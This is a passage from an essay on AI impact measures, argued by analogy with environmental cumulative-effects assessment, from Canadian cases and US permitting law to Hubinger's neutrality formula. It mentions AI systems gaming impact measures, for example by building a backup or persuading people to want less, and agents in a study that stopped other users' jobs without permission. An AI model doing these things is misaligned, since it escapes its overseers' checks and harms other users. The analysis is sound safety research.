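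| Estimate the combined stress | 4,700 hectares, or 47% of the range | facts, though uncertain ones |
| Compare it with a limit | at most 40% of the range | a judgment about what is acceptable |

The mine alone takes 7% of the range, which might not worry anyone. Together with everything else on the list, it brings the total loss above the limit. But if the assessor leaves out the gas field because no company has applied for a permit yet, the total is 38% and the mine passes.

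The size of the study area can matter just as much. Therivel and Ross examined how assessments deal with scale, in which they include area, level of detail and period of time. Suppose a company wants to clear 50 hectares of woodland in a valley, and the limit for all clearing is 20%. The totals below include the company's 50 hectares.

| Study area | Original woodland | Cleared by all projects | Share |
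|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 500 hectares | 125 hectares | 25% |
| District | 10,000 hectares | 500 hectares | 5% |
| Region | 100,000 hectares | 30,000 hectares | 30% |

The project exceeds the limit when measured across the valley, falls well below it across the district, and exceeds it again across the region, where loggers have cleared a lot of other land. An AI impact measure that divides change by the size of the environment also depends on the area chosen, since a broken vase is a larger share of a room than of a city.

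### The record in Canada

Canada's environmental assessment act of 1995 required assessors to consider cumulative effects. In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006), Duinker and Greig, who had taught, reviewed and carried out such assessments for about two decades, described the practice as "in dire straits". Greig (2008), in *Refocusing Cumulative Effects Assessment*, called the results "hugely disappointing". Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker (2016), in *Looking Up, Down, and Sideways*, still found weak understanding and slow progress, with some people treating the work as a legal formality on the way to finishing a single project's assessment.

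Greig quotes the assessor Bill Ross, who said that thinking people worry about "the cumulative effects of everything" rather than the effects of a particular project. But each permit covers a particular project, and the company applying for it has little reason to study what its neighbours have done and no power to stop them. This presumably explains part of the poor record.

For decades, British Columbia allowed logging, oil and gas wells, roads and other development in the territory of the Blueberry River First Nations, in the northeast of the province. The Blueberry sued over the combined effects of this development rather than any one permit. In 1899, the Crown's treaty negotiators had promised that Indigenous people would be as free to hunt and fish after signing the treaty as if they had never signed it. In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Justice Burke of the Supreme Court of British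 Columbia ruled that the province had breached the treaty by allowing so much development without assessing its cumulative effects.

By 2016, 73% of the area in the claim was within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance, and by 2018, 85% was. Less than 14% of the area was intact forest. Such figures depend heavily on the choice of 250 metres. A straight road 10 metres wide and 10 kilometres long covers 10 hectares, but with 250 metres added on each side, it covers 510. The smaller area may be the right one for counting lost trees, and the larger one for measuring effects on animals that avoid roads and on the people who hunt them.

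Chief Yahey had testified that industry had ended the peaceful enjoyment of 80% of a family trapline, and the province argued that 20% must therefore remain. Justice Burke replied that deciding whether the province had infringed the treaty was "not a mathematical exercise". She considered the maps together with the decline of moose and caribou and the testimony of hunters, and concluded that the Blueberry could no longer meaningfully hunt, fish and trap as part of their way of life.

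The standard for that conclusion came from the treaty. The manager responsible for the province's own method testified that it never set thresholds for acceptable change. Provincial officials had chosen four things to assess (forest biodiversity, aquatic ecosystems, grizzly bears and moose), but by the summer of 2020 they had finished only the report on grizzly bears. A forester who had to decide how much timber companies could cut found it difficult to work out what that report implied for the decision.

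Years earlier, a provincial board had recognised that deciding what people value is a social and political process, while working out how human activity affects those values should be a scientific one. *Yahey* supports that division. Scientists could measure the disturbance without consulting the treaty, but they could not tell from the measurements alone whether 85% was too much. The treaty predated the dispute, as a limit that a government fixes in advance would, but it was still a promise about what mattered to the people who signed it.

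*Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8* (Hamilton and Ettinger, 2021) reports that the court ordered the province to negotiate with the Blueberry on a system for managing cumulative effects. The province did not appeal, according to JFK Law (2021), and the two sides reached an agreement. *Regulation and Litigation of Cumulative Effects Post-Yahey* describes almost identical claims by Indigenous groups elsewhere in Canada.

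### Whose effects belong in the total?

The US Supreme Court has narrowed the range of effects that agencies must study. Its *Seven County* decision of May 2025 concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, had studied the line itself but had not analysed in detail the extra drilling in the basin or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast, although the line was meant to increase oil production. A lower court found the study inadequate, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0.

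Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, explain that an agency no longer has to study the effects of separate projects that are distant in time or place, or outside its authority. It may still have to study distant effects of the project itself, such as polluted water that harms fish many miles downstream. The Court accepted that people might foresee the extra drilling, but held that a board with no power over oil wells is not a legally relevant cause of their effects.

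A practical argument for such a rule is that an assessor has to stop somewhere. Justice Sotomayor, who reached the same result on narrower grounds, argued that the law requires a study only if it could produce information the agency could act on. A railway board with no authority to reject a line over refinery smoke would gain little from measuring the smoke.

Every agency may leave the smoke out of its total. The Court expected other agencies to study the drilling and refining in their own reviews. Kranz and Perls object that the Court gave no evidence that they would, and did not address the likelihood that more projects will become exempt from review. They also worry about segmentation, in which an agency divides a project into parts so that each looks minor. Paterson argues that agencies can now get the same result without dividing the project, by citing the limits of their own authority.

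Courts have applied the decision broadly. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a ruling that the Forest Service did not have to add the effects of a separate housing development to those of a mine. *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Interior Department dropped its requirement to analyse cumulative impacts. Agencies may still study these impacts voluntarily.

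Designers of AI systems could adopt a similar rule and score each system only on what it controls. A system that buys raw materials for the chemical plant would then get no penalty for the plant's poisonous gas, even if it bought the ingredients for the more poisonous reaction. This does little harm if the system that runs the plant has its own impact penalty, but otherwise no penalty covers the gas. What a system controls also depends on its permissions rather than on physics, so it changes whenever somebody changes those permissions.

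### A thousand jobs below the limit

Even a single system can do great damage in small steps if its designer measures each step against a fresh baseline. Suppose an AI system manages drainage for farms around a 1,000-hectare marsh and must stop and ask whenever the measured loss of marsh is more than 1 hectare. Each job drains half a hectare.

| Job | Total drained | Loss compared with inaction from the previous step | Loss compared with inaction from the start |
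|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 hectares | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 hectare | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 hectares | 0.5 | 1.5 (the system stops) |
| 1,000 | 500 hectares | 0.5 | not reached |

With the previous-step baseline, the system drains half the marsh without ever asking. This resembles Pauly's shifting baseline, except that it shifts with every job instead of every generation of scientists.

Replacing the limit with a penalty helps in simple cases. Suppose the system loses 1 point for each hectare it drains. A thousand jobs that each drain half a hectare add up to a penalty of 500 points, the same as if the designer measured the whole loss once at the end. The totals match because the penalty is proportional to the loss. A designer who wants to penalize large losses disproportionately might square the number of hectares. The penalty for each job is then 0.5² = 0.25 points, and a thousand jobs add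 up to 250. If the designer measured the whole loss once from the start, the penalty would be 500² = 250,000. Resetting the baseline before each job therefore removes nearly all of the extra protection that the designer wanted.

A fixed baseline has problems of its own, such as the incentive to put the vase back on the conveyor belt. It also protects the marsh only while the baseline stays fixed. If the farmers start a new session of the system for every job, "inaction from the start" means the start of that job, and the measured impact never exceeds half a hectare. Somebody has to decide how far back to count, as an assessor does, and whether to include what other systems have drained.

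British Columbia's rules for some old-growth forests include the kind of limit needed for the marsh. Government guidance treats oil and gas activity as harmful if it takes the total disturbance above 5% of a large protected area, or 10% of a small one. Each new clearing is therefore added to all the earlier ones, whoever made them. An AI system could use such a limit if it had access to a shared record that covered the marsh, but somebody would still have to choose the percentage.

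### Two systems that each score zero

A shared record would also help with a problem that Armstrong noticed. Suppose two AI systems are both assigned to drain a 100-hectare marsh, and each would take over if the other stopped. Each measures its impact by comparing what happens with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Since the other system would then have drained all 100 hectares, each calculates an impact of zero. Both scores are correct by this definition, even though the marsh has been drained. A system might even create this situation by building a backup, after which its own actions would make no measurable difference.

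Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each system indifferent to whether the others exist. Each would then calculate its impact as if the other were off, and get 100 hectares. They say this patches one particular problem and doesn't prove that there are no others.

The patch can also hide an effect. Armstrong and Levinstein exploit this to get useful work out of low-impact AIs. In their example, people want to use a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and another supplies the vertical one. Each assumes that the other is off and that the laser will therefore miss, so supplying the correct coordinate seems to have little impact. Because both supply correct coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid.

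Harm can have the same structure. Suppose one system switches off a gas alarm to save electricity while another opens a valve to clean a pipe. The gas poisons the people in the building, who would have left in time if the alarm had been on. The table counts the damage in each case as 100.

| Case | Each system's impact if the other is working | Each system's impact if the other is off | Damage from both together |
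|---|---|---|---|
| Either system can drain the marsh alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The alarm and the valve | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The two systems' scores add up to either 0 or 200, never 100. A designer can avoid scores of zero by using whichever assumption gives the larger number, but this counts the same damage twice.

In *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley gave a way to divide the total exactly. The designer imagines switching the systems on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much damage each one adds. At the marsh, whichever system is switched on first adds 100 and the second adds nothing. With the alarm and the valve, the first adds nothing and the second adds 100. Each system averages 50 in both cases, so the scores add up to 100.

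Shapley's method divides an impact fairly among the systems that contribute to it. This requires knowing what would happen with every combination of systems, and thirty systems have more than a billion combinations. The method also requires a number for the total damage, but it does not help a designer decide what the impact is.

### Impact budgets and gradual drift

Turner hoped in 2018 that a good impact measure would make such calculations unnecessary. If each system has a limited impact budget, and a group of systems can never have more impact than the sum of their budgets, then limiting each system also limits the group. Turner thought this could slow dangerous changes and prevent surprises from any single system.

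The alarm and valve example shows that a simple measure can fail this condition. If each system assumes that the other is off, each stays within a budget of 1, but together they cause damage of 100. A measure based on options might do better, because switching off the alarm changes what the first system could do next, including to the people in the building. But the measure would detect this change only if an auxiliary goal depended on the alarm.

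Even if the condition holds, the sum can be large. A million systems with a budget of 10 units each may use 10 million units. To protect the marsh, somebody has to set the total first and then divide it among the systems, which raises the question of who should get more. A farmer whose only field floods every spring could argue for a larger share than a neighbour who wants a tennis court.

Christiano's question to Turner, whether a gradual loss of human control involves more impact than the outcomes people intend, also applies to budgets. Christiano expects AI to make the world change faster and become more complicated, until people depend on AI for everything and can no longer choose where they are going. This could happen over months or years without a system that was supposed to have a small impact ever having a large one. People would be using AI to negotiate agreements, improve institutions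 and manage the effects of other AI, and these uses are all meant to change the world.

Turner replied that limits on individual systems could still slow the process and might allow people to build safe advisory systems. It is reasonable to hope that such limits would help with accidents and with sudden gains in power by one machine. But this does not answer Christiano's question, because tighter limits would restrict the agreements and the better institutions along with the drift. Christiano accepted that a low-impact measure would be useful if everybody had agreed not to transform society with AI and feared doing so by accident, but he thought that unlikely.

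Experiments with AI agents show another weakness of individual budgets. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving several people who share something scarce. Either a single agent coordinated for everyone, or each person had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. In one test, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so somebody had to move a routine appointment and find that patient a new time. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, one of the five models tested.

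| Shared resource | Measure of success | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | value of released work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with each patient's details spread over several calls | both patients get suitable appointments | 85% | 70% |

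Much of the loss came from agents that did too little. As the groups sharing the computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. An agent that never acts has no impact when impact is measured against inaction, so agents whose users got nothing from the budget would have scored perfectly under a penalty on each agent's impact.

Other agents, based on GPT and Qwen models, did too much, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per trial. An impact penalty might have discouraged this, but trials with such interference usually ended with more valuable work finished. The penalty would have protected individual users but left the group somewhat worse off, and somebody would have had to decide whether that was worth it.

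The best remedy for the computing budget was to add a leader and tell it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then did better than the coordinator. At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from about 71% to 95% across all scenarios, compared with 84% for the coordinator. Both improvements came from telling the agents what mattered. This is only indirect evidence about impact measures, because none of the agents had an impact penalty and most of the losses were work left undone rather than damage to the surroundings.

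### Adding effects that interact

The effects discussed so far at least share a common unit, such as hectares of marsh. The textbook chapter *Cumulative Environmental Effects Assessment* notes that effects can also interact, making the combined result larger or smaller than the sum, and that experts have not agreed on how to define a cumulative effect.

Whether a second effect makes the total impact larger or smaller depends on what the assessor chooses to measure. For example, one factory on a river might release hydrochloric acid and another caustic soda, a strong alkali. In the right proportions, the two chemicals neutralise each other and form salt, so their effects cancel if the assessor measures acidity but not if the assessor measures saltiness. A fish that tolerates salt may be safe only when both factories are running, while a plant that salt kills may be worse off.

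The choice of scale matters even when everybody agrees on the component. Suppose each of two pollutants alone kills 40% of the fish in a lake. Simple addition predicts that both together will kill 80%. But if the second pollutant kills 40% of the fish that survive the first, the prediction is 40 + 24 = 64%. If biologists then find that 70% have died, the pollutants weakened each other's effects by the first calculation and strengthened them by the second. The biologists can agree on how many fish died, but whether that number shows an interaction depends on what they count as no interaction.

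Totals can also leave out how effects are distributed. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents in groups of nine each chose between two resources, A and B, or waited. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. Researchers compared groups whose agents all received the same number as evidence with groups whose agents received a mix of numbers. Agents chose A 160 times out of 216 when given the same number and 158 times when given mixed numbers, but nine of the groups with mixed numbers finished all their jobs.

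Suppose there are two groups of nine agents, and each agent chooses A or B. If all nine agents in one group choose A, while three in the other choose A and six choose B, neither group finishes. If six choose A and three choose B in each group, both finish. The totals are 12 for A and 6 for B in both cases, so a measure that added up individual choices would treat the two outcomes as the same.

A defender of neutral measures can answer that designers should compare the world with all the systems running to a world with none of them running, instead of adding effects. In the first world, the acid and the alkali have already reacted, and the alarm is already off when the valve opens, so the designer needs no formula for combining separate effects. This answers the problem of interaction well, but the designer still needs a deviation measure to compare the two worlds, and that measure must specify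 whether less acid makes up for more salt.

The comparison also requires specifying what would have happened without the systems, which is harder for a group of systems than for one. If a hundred farmers use AI systems to drain a marsh, the marsh might have stayed wet without any of the systems, or the farmers might have dug the ditches themselves.

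## Can a measure be impartial between people with different aims?

When farmers drain a marsh, they gain fields and duck hunters lose their hunting ground. Both groups can agree that 500 hectares were drained and still disagree about whether that was a loss. A designer who can't find a value-free measure might therefore settle for an impartial one, which takes everybody's aims into account and favours none of them.

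Turner's essay series *Reframing Impact* moves in this direction. *Attainable Utility Theory* (Turner, 2019) holds that an event has impact on someone when it changes how well that person can get what they want. Attainable utility preservation tracks the same quantity for a machine. When a passenger names an address, the taxi driver's plans for the next hour change. By this account, though, the address has no impact on a driver who is equally happy to go anywhere, because that driver can still get as much as before. Losing the taxi would have a large impact on the same driver.

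Turner conceded to a reader that the claim is tautological, but thought it worth making because earlier work had described impact as disruption of the environment. Another reader asked which sense of "want" the account relied on, and Turner had not yet considered this at length. The sense matters because, if a village shop stops selling cigarettes, a smoker who is trying to quit becomes less able to get what they crave but more able to get what they have decided to want.

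### Impact on some goals and impact on nearly all

*Value Impact*, another essay in the series, describes robots on a distant planet that care only about collecting pebbles. If all their pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, the robots lose everything they value, while a human would hardly mind. Turner calls this value impact, because it depends on having a particular goal. An asteroid that hits the Earth has objective impact, because it is bad for anyone living there, whatever they want, since they can't pursue any goal once they are dead. "Objective" here means that the impact holds across goals, not that a physicist could measure it. Objective impact also depends on location, since the robots on their own planet lose nothing when the asteroid hits ours.

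A penalty on objective impact alone would be impartial in a clear sense. One reader asked whether an event had to affect 50% of agents, 10% or 0.01% to count as objective impact. Turner declined to set a threshold because he expected natural events to affect either a very high or a very low percentage. Other readers found cases in between, such as a non-transferable $100 voucher for a single chain of games shops. Another reader pointed out that cash would be useless to robots that traded in pebbles, and Turner agreed that the importance of resources depends heavily on context.

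Most of what environmental assessors study is more like the voucher than the asteroid. In Turner's own example, flooding a forest lowers the deer's chance of survival and raises that of the fish. A measure of objective impact could rule out the asteroid, but it would be little help to an official deciding whether to build a dam.

### Measuring neutrality as a spread

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, proposed to measure how evenly a system helps different objectives. The proposal, in Hubinger (2019), *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, starts with an optimiser, f, which is a method for turning any objective into behaviour that pursues it. The designer gives f to each objective y in a set Y, one at a time, and records how much better y does than if the system had done nothing. The measure is the spread of those gains:

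neutrality(f, Y) = standard deviation, over all y in Y, of [ V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op) ]

V_y is the expected total score under objective y, with later scores counting for less. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. It is zero when every objective gains equally, so a higher number means a less neutral optimiser, despite the measure's name.

Suppose a town can use the same AI system to improve health, schooling or factory output. The table gives four invented sets of results.

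| Health | Schooling | Output | Average absolute change | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +4 | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| +1 | +2 | +9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| −4 | +4 | +4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| −4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 0 |

In the second row, the mean gain is 4 and the distances from it are −3, −2 and 5. Their squares average 12.7, and the square root of that is about 3.6. A penalty that averages absolute changes gives all four rows the same score. Hubinger's first version also used absolute values, which would have given the third row a spread of zero. After Turner suggested dropping them, Hubinger agreed that an optimiser shouldn't hurt some values while helping others.

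The fourth row also has a spread of zero, because a system that harms every objective equally is neutral by this formula. Hubinger did not intend the formula as a complete test of safety. Hubinger was concerned that an AI system might shift resources from some values to others, as in the second row. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020) imagines a system that tries to do whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asks, but is much better at making money than at leaving the world in a good state. Competition might force Google to rely on it anyway, which would favor profit over Pichai's other values.

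Turner offered a maze as a further test. Half of the possible destinations lie behind a one-way door on the left and half behind one on the right, so a policy that goes through either door gives up the other half. Yet an optimiser that takes each owner through the correct door gets a spread of zero, provided all the owners value reaching their destinations equally. Hubinger's formula therefore checks fairness between a system's possible owners, but not between the owner and everybody else in the maze.

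Hubinger made a similar distinction in reply to another of Turner's objections. The essay had said that actions have objective impact to the extent that they are not neutral. Turner noted that avoiding deactivation helps with almost every goal, so it should produce very little spread. Hubinger answered that the essay had mixed two ideas. The formula concerns whether a single AI, copied many times and put to work for different values, would favour some of those values. Objective impact concerns whether resources move between the agents who actually exist.

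### Which goals, and in what units?

If the designer leaves factory output off the list, the second row contains only gains of 1 and 2, and its spread falls from 3.6 to 0.5. The same optimiser now looks almost neutral. The measure depends on having a set that contains all the values we care about, which Hubinger listed as a problem for future work.

The gains also need a common unit. Hubinger assumes in a footnote that the scores are already comparable, but there are several reasonable ways to make them so. Suppose the system raises health from 10 points to 20, out of an attainable 100, and schooling from 50 to 60, out of an attainable 60. Both gains are 10 points, but health gets a ninth of its possible improvement while schooling gets all of it.

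| Unit | Gain for health | Gain for schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 10 | 10 |
| Percentage of the starting score | 100% | 20% |
| Share of the possible improvement | 11% | 100% |

The system is neutral by the first standard, favours health by the second and favours schooling by the third.

A commenter raised a related difficulty about goals that nobody can achieve, such as making a perpetual motion machine. If two ordinary goals, such as making more paperclips, gain 4 points each and the impossible one gains nothing, the spread is 1.9, although the optimiser has done as well as anyone could for all three. The commenter thought that rescaling the goals might fix this but didn't know how to do it. Dividing each goal's gain by its largest possible gain fails, because for a perpetual motion machine that means dividing zero by zero.

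Hubinger's 2020 essay replaces gains with ranks. The designer lists the available options from best to worst by a given goal and finds the smallest top fraction, q, from which a random pick would do at least as well as the system. The system's optimisation power for that goal is −log₂ q. If it does as well as a random pick from the best 1/1,024 of the options, its power is 10, whether the goal is easy or hard. The designer then calculates the spread of these powers instead of the gains.

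Using ranks removes the problem of units, since multiplying a goal's scores by a hundred doesn't change the order of the options. But ranks depend on which options are on the list and how probable each one is. The best of 8 equally likely options has a power of 3, but if the designer adds 56 useless options that are just as likely, its power rises to 6. Hubinger suggests giving simpler policies more weight, which at least sets the probabilities without reference to anyone's wishes.

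Impossible goals still cause trouble. No option can produce perpetual motion, so all options tie for best, and even doing nothing counts as highly optimised for that goal. Hubinger excludes such goals by requiring that a pick from a smaller top fraction of the options always has a better expected result. Excluding impossible goals is harmless, but the requirement also excludes any goal that somebody can fully satisfy. The comparison would include a villager who always wants more money but leave out a neighbour who wants only a dry cellar and a quiet night, because the neighbour has nothing more to gain after getting both.

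In the discussion of the first essay, a commenter relayed Hubinger's view that the formula was a starting point and not necessarily close to a final solution. Hubinger accepted that some optimisers work better for some values than for others, but didn't think the problem was "that bad", and mainly wanted to avoid systematic favouritism towards goals that are easy to specify. Another participant doubted that anyone could cleanly separate an optimiser from its objectives, or that neutrality made sense apart from the environment the system acts in. The maze supports the second doubt, because an optimiser that can only turn left is perfectly neutral if both doors lead to the same place.

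### How loud is "very substantial"?

Environmental assessors can ask the people affected how significant an impact is, so they don't have to list every possible goal. Wood and Becker (2004), in *Evaluating and Communicating Impact Significance in EIA*, did this for a proposed wind farm at Thorney, near Peterborough in England. They recorded working turbines at various distances and played 30 20-second clips to people with a stake in the project. Each listener rated how well words such as "slight", "moderate" and "very substantial" described the noise.

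Wood and Becker treated each word as a fuzzy set, which a noise can belong to by degrees, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The developer, for example, placed 43 decibels in "slight" to degree 0.6 and in "moderate" to degree 0.4. The groups differed most strikingly over "very substantial":

| Group | Where "very substantial" began to apply |
|---|---|
| Developer | at no level |
| Noise consultant | rose steeply between 53 and 56 decibels |
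| Council for the Protection of Rural England, a countryside charity | rose steeply between 53 and 56 decibels |
| Residents of Thorney, the nearest village | already 0.1 to 0.2 between 36 and 48 decibels |

Sound at 53 decibels carries about fifty times as much energy as sound at 36. Residents of Crowland, a village 5 kilometres from the site, were less sensitive to the noise than residents of Thorney. They all heard the same recordings, so the groups disagreed about what the noise meant to them, not about how loud it was.

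Six groups also rated how acceptable each noise level was. Their ratings were fairly close below about 37 decibels and above 50, and differed most between 38 and 45, near the existing noise level in the area. To combine the ratings, Wood and Becker took either the highest or the lowest at each level. They described taking the highest as precautionary when the word being rated expresses how significant an impact is. For "acceptable", however, taking the highest is lax, because that rating comes from the most tolerant group.

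Averaging, which Wood and Becker did not use here, would hide the disagreement. Suppose six groups at one site rate a noise as acceptable to degrees 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, while all six groups at another site rate it 0.6. Both sites average 0.6, though two groups at the first find the noise close to intolerable. The average also depends on what counts as a group. If the developer's bank joins the first panel and also rates the noise 1, the average rises to 0.66. Similarly, weighting features equally favours whatever has the most entries.

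Some averaging may have happened within each group before the groups were compared. For the public workshops, Wood and Becker polled each group to get a single curve. In the usual form of this method, a value of 0.2 means that one person in five applied the word. A village where one resident in five finds the noise unbearable would then look the same as a village where everyone finds it slightly unbearable.

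An assessor could report the spread, 0.34 at the first site and zero at the second, next to the average, which would help an official see the conflict. A regularizer has to combine both numbers into one penalty, so its designer would have to decide how heavily to weigh disagreement against noise. Wood and Becker expected developers to resist even reporting both numbers, because it would greatly reduce developers' control over an assessment's conclusions.

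### Whose aims count?

A system can be neutral between goals while favouring one person over another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in gridworlds to increase a user's influence over what happens next, without telling the assistants what the user wanted. Influence means how much knowing a person's actions reduces uncertainty about the future state. If a bystander has four equally likely moves that lead to four different states, their influence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the assistant makes all four moves lead to the same state, the bystander's influence is zero.

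Compared with a reference assistant, the assistants reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and the results depended strongly on the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving the rest of the team nowhere to meet. Leaving out the manager's goals doesn't help the team, because the designer has already chosen whose influence to increase.

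The obvious remedy is to include everybody. In *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), a system receives extra reward according to how well others can expect to do after it has finished. A number called a "caring coefficient" sets how much each person's prospects count. The designer can add up the weighted prospects or look only at whoever is worst off. Suppose one plan leaves three people with prospects of 10, 10 and 1, and another leaves them with 6 each. If everyone has the same coefficient, adding up favors the first plan, while looking only at the worst off favors the second.

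| Rule | First plan | Second plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal coefficients | 21 | 18 | first |
| Worst-off person, equal coefficients | 1 | 6 | second |
| Sum, third person counts double | 22 | 24 | second |

The first two rules both treat the three people alike, but they lead to different plans. So even a designer determined to be impartial must choose between a larger total and a more equal share, a choice people have argued about for centuries.

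Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also want a system to consider "passive or reactive processes such as climate or waterways". Somebody then has to specify what is good for a river, and anglers and barge owners may want different things from it. Animals at least have aims, but there are more than a billion insects for every human. If each animal had an equal coefficient, insects' aims would determine almost all of the total. Including organisations can count the same people twice. If Google and each of its shareholders have coefficients, the shareholders' interest in profit enters the total once through the company and again through the shareholders themselves.

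Some of the people who will live beside the turbines haven't been born yet, so they can't attend a workshop about the noise. It may also be impossible to compare their prospects with and without the project. Naiff and Goel observed that small disturbances can change who is born, so a person who exists in one case may not exist in the other. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A designer could avoid it by comparing how well off people are in each case, whoever they turn out to be, but that means giving up the idea that impact is always a change for a particular person.

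Giving equal weight to all possible goals avoids choosing between groups, but it can be unfair to the people who exist. Suppose a river has 100 possible uses, and the people of a town care about only two, drinking and fishing. A factory would make both impossible while opening up three uses that nobody wants. With equal weights, the factory counts as a net gain of one use, although the town would lose everything it wanted from the river.

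Counting only people's present aims also has drawbacks. If nobody in the town swims yet, such a measure would let the factory make the river unfit for swimming without penalty, even though people might later want to swim there. A system could also reduce its measured impact by persuading people to want less. The best argument for a broad set of goals is that people don't fully know what they will want, so they have reason to keep many options open. How broad the set should be depends on how people's aims might plausibly change.

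Hubinger wrote in 2020 that the set should contain the values "we might actually want our AI systems to pursue". This is sensible, but it means judging the goals before measuring neutrality between them. Turner has imagined an AI that leaves people free to pursue almost any goal but stops anyone who wants to torture. If the set includes torture, Hubinger's formula rates this AI as less neutral than one that helps torturers as much as everyone else.

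## Can the measuring be separated from the judging?

Yudkowsky suggests using impact measures in a way that leaves people to judge which effects matter. The system would list the large impacts of its plan, sorted by size, rather than subtract a penalty, and its operators would decide which to accept. Yudkowsky thinks this could be useful even if nobody can simply tell a machine to minimise its impact.

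The chemical plant shows why this is attractive. A penalty on mass favoured the poisonous reaction, but an operator who reads that one reaction releases 50 tonnes of oxygen and the other 2 tonnes of poisonous gas will choose the oxygen. The system only has to predict what each reaction releases, because the operator cares about the people downwind. ISO 14044's ban on weighting divides the work in much the same way.

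This division of labour requires the system to report facts without making its own value judgments. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether even a careful scientist can do that.

### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting a probability

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

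Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, concluded instead that scientists should report probabilities for other people to act on, and should not accept hypotheses at all. Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician wants it for a child and a vet wants it for a pet monkey. Suppose, with invented figures, that the batch is 99% likely to be safe and that a safe dose is worth 1 point to either patient. A dose with live virus is worth −10 points to the monkey and −1,000 to the child.

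- monkey: 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89, so the vet should use the vaccine
- child: 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, so the physician should not

If a scientist simply declares the batch safe, the physician makes a mistake, and if the scientist declares it unsafe, the vet does. Both can use the 99% figure, and the scientist doesn't need to know who the patients are to report it.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities.

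An AI system could follow Jeffrey's advice more easily than a physicist could, because it can attach a probability to every line of a report. But it still has to stop calculating at some point. If another hour of simulation might change a forecast from 1% to 3%, somebody has to decide whether to run it, and that decision depends on what could go wrong.

### Choosing a cut-off

Suppose a system plans a week of maintenance at the chemical plant and forecasts 11,120 possible harmful side effects. It gives 20 of them a probability of 50%, 100 a probability of 10%, 1,000 a probability of 1% and 10,000 a probability of 0.1%. If the forecasts are accurate, each group will produce 10 harms on average. The designer sets a probability cut-off, and the system reports only effects at or above it.

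| Cut-off | Effects reported | Harms reported | False alarms | Harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 10% | 120 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 1% | 1,120 | 30 | 1,090 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 11,120 | 40 | 11,080 | 0 |

A lower cut-off misses fewer harms but raises more false alarms, and the forecasts don't determine which cut-off is best. Suppose missing a harm is k times as bad as raising a false alarm. The system should then report an effect of probability p when p × k is greater than 1 − p, which means:

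p > 1/(k + 1)

The right cut-off is 10% if k is 9, and 1% if k is 99. An engineer who sets the cut-off at 1% has in effect decided that a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without realising it. By using the same cut-off for every harm, the engineer has also treated chipped paint and a gas leak as equally bad. Giving them different cut-offs would mean deciding how much worse the leak is, which was supposed to be the operators' job.

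Under Jeffrey's approach, the system could store all 11,120 forecasts and let each reader choose a cut-off, as the physician and the vet chose theirs. The person who has to act on the forecast would still make a value judgment. This is a good answer if people have time to use it, but reading the full list at ten seconds per entry takes about 31 hours.

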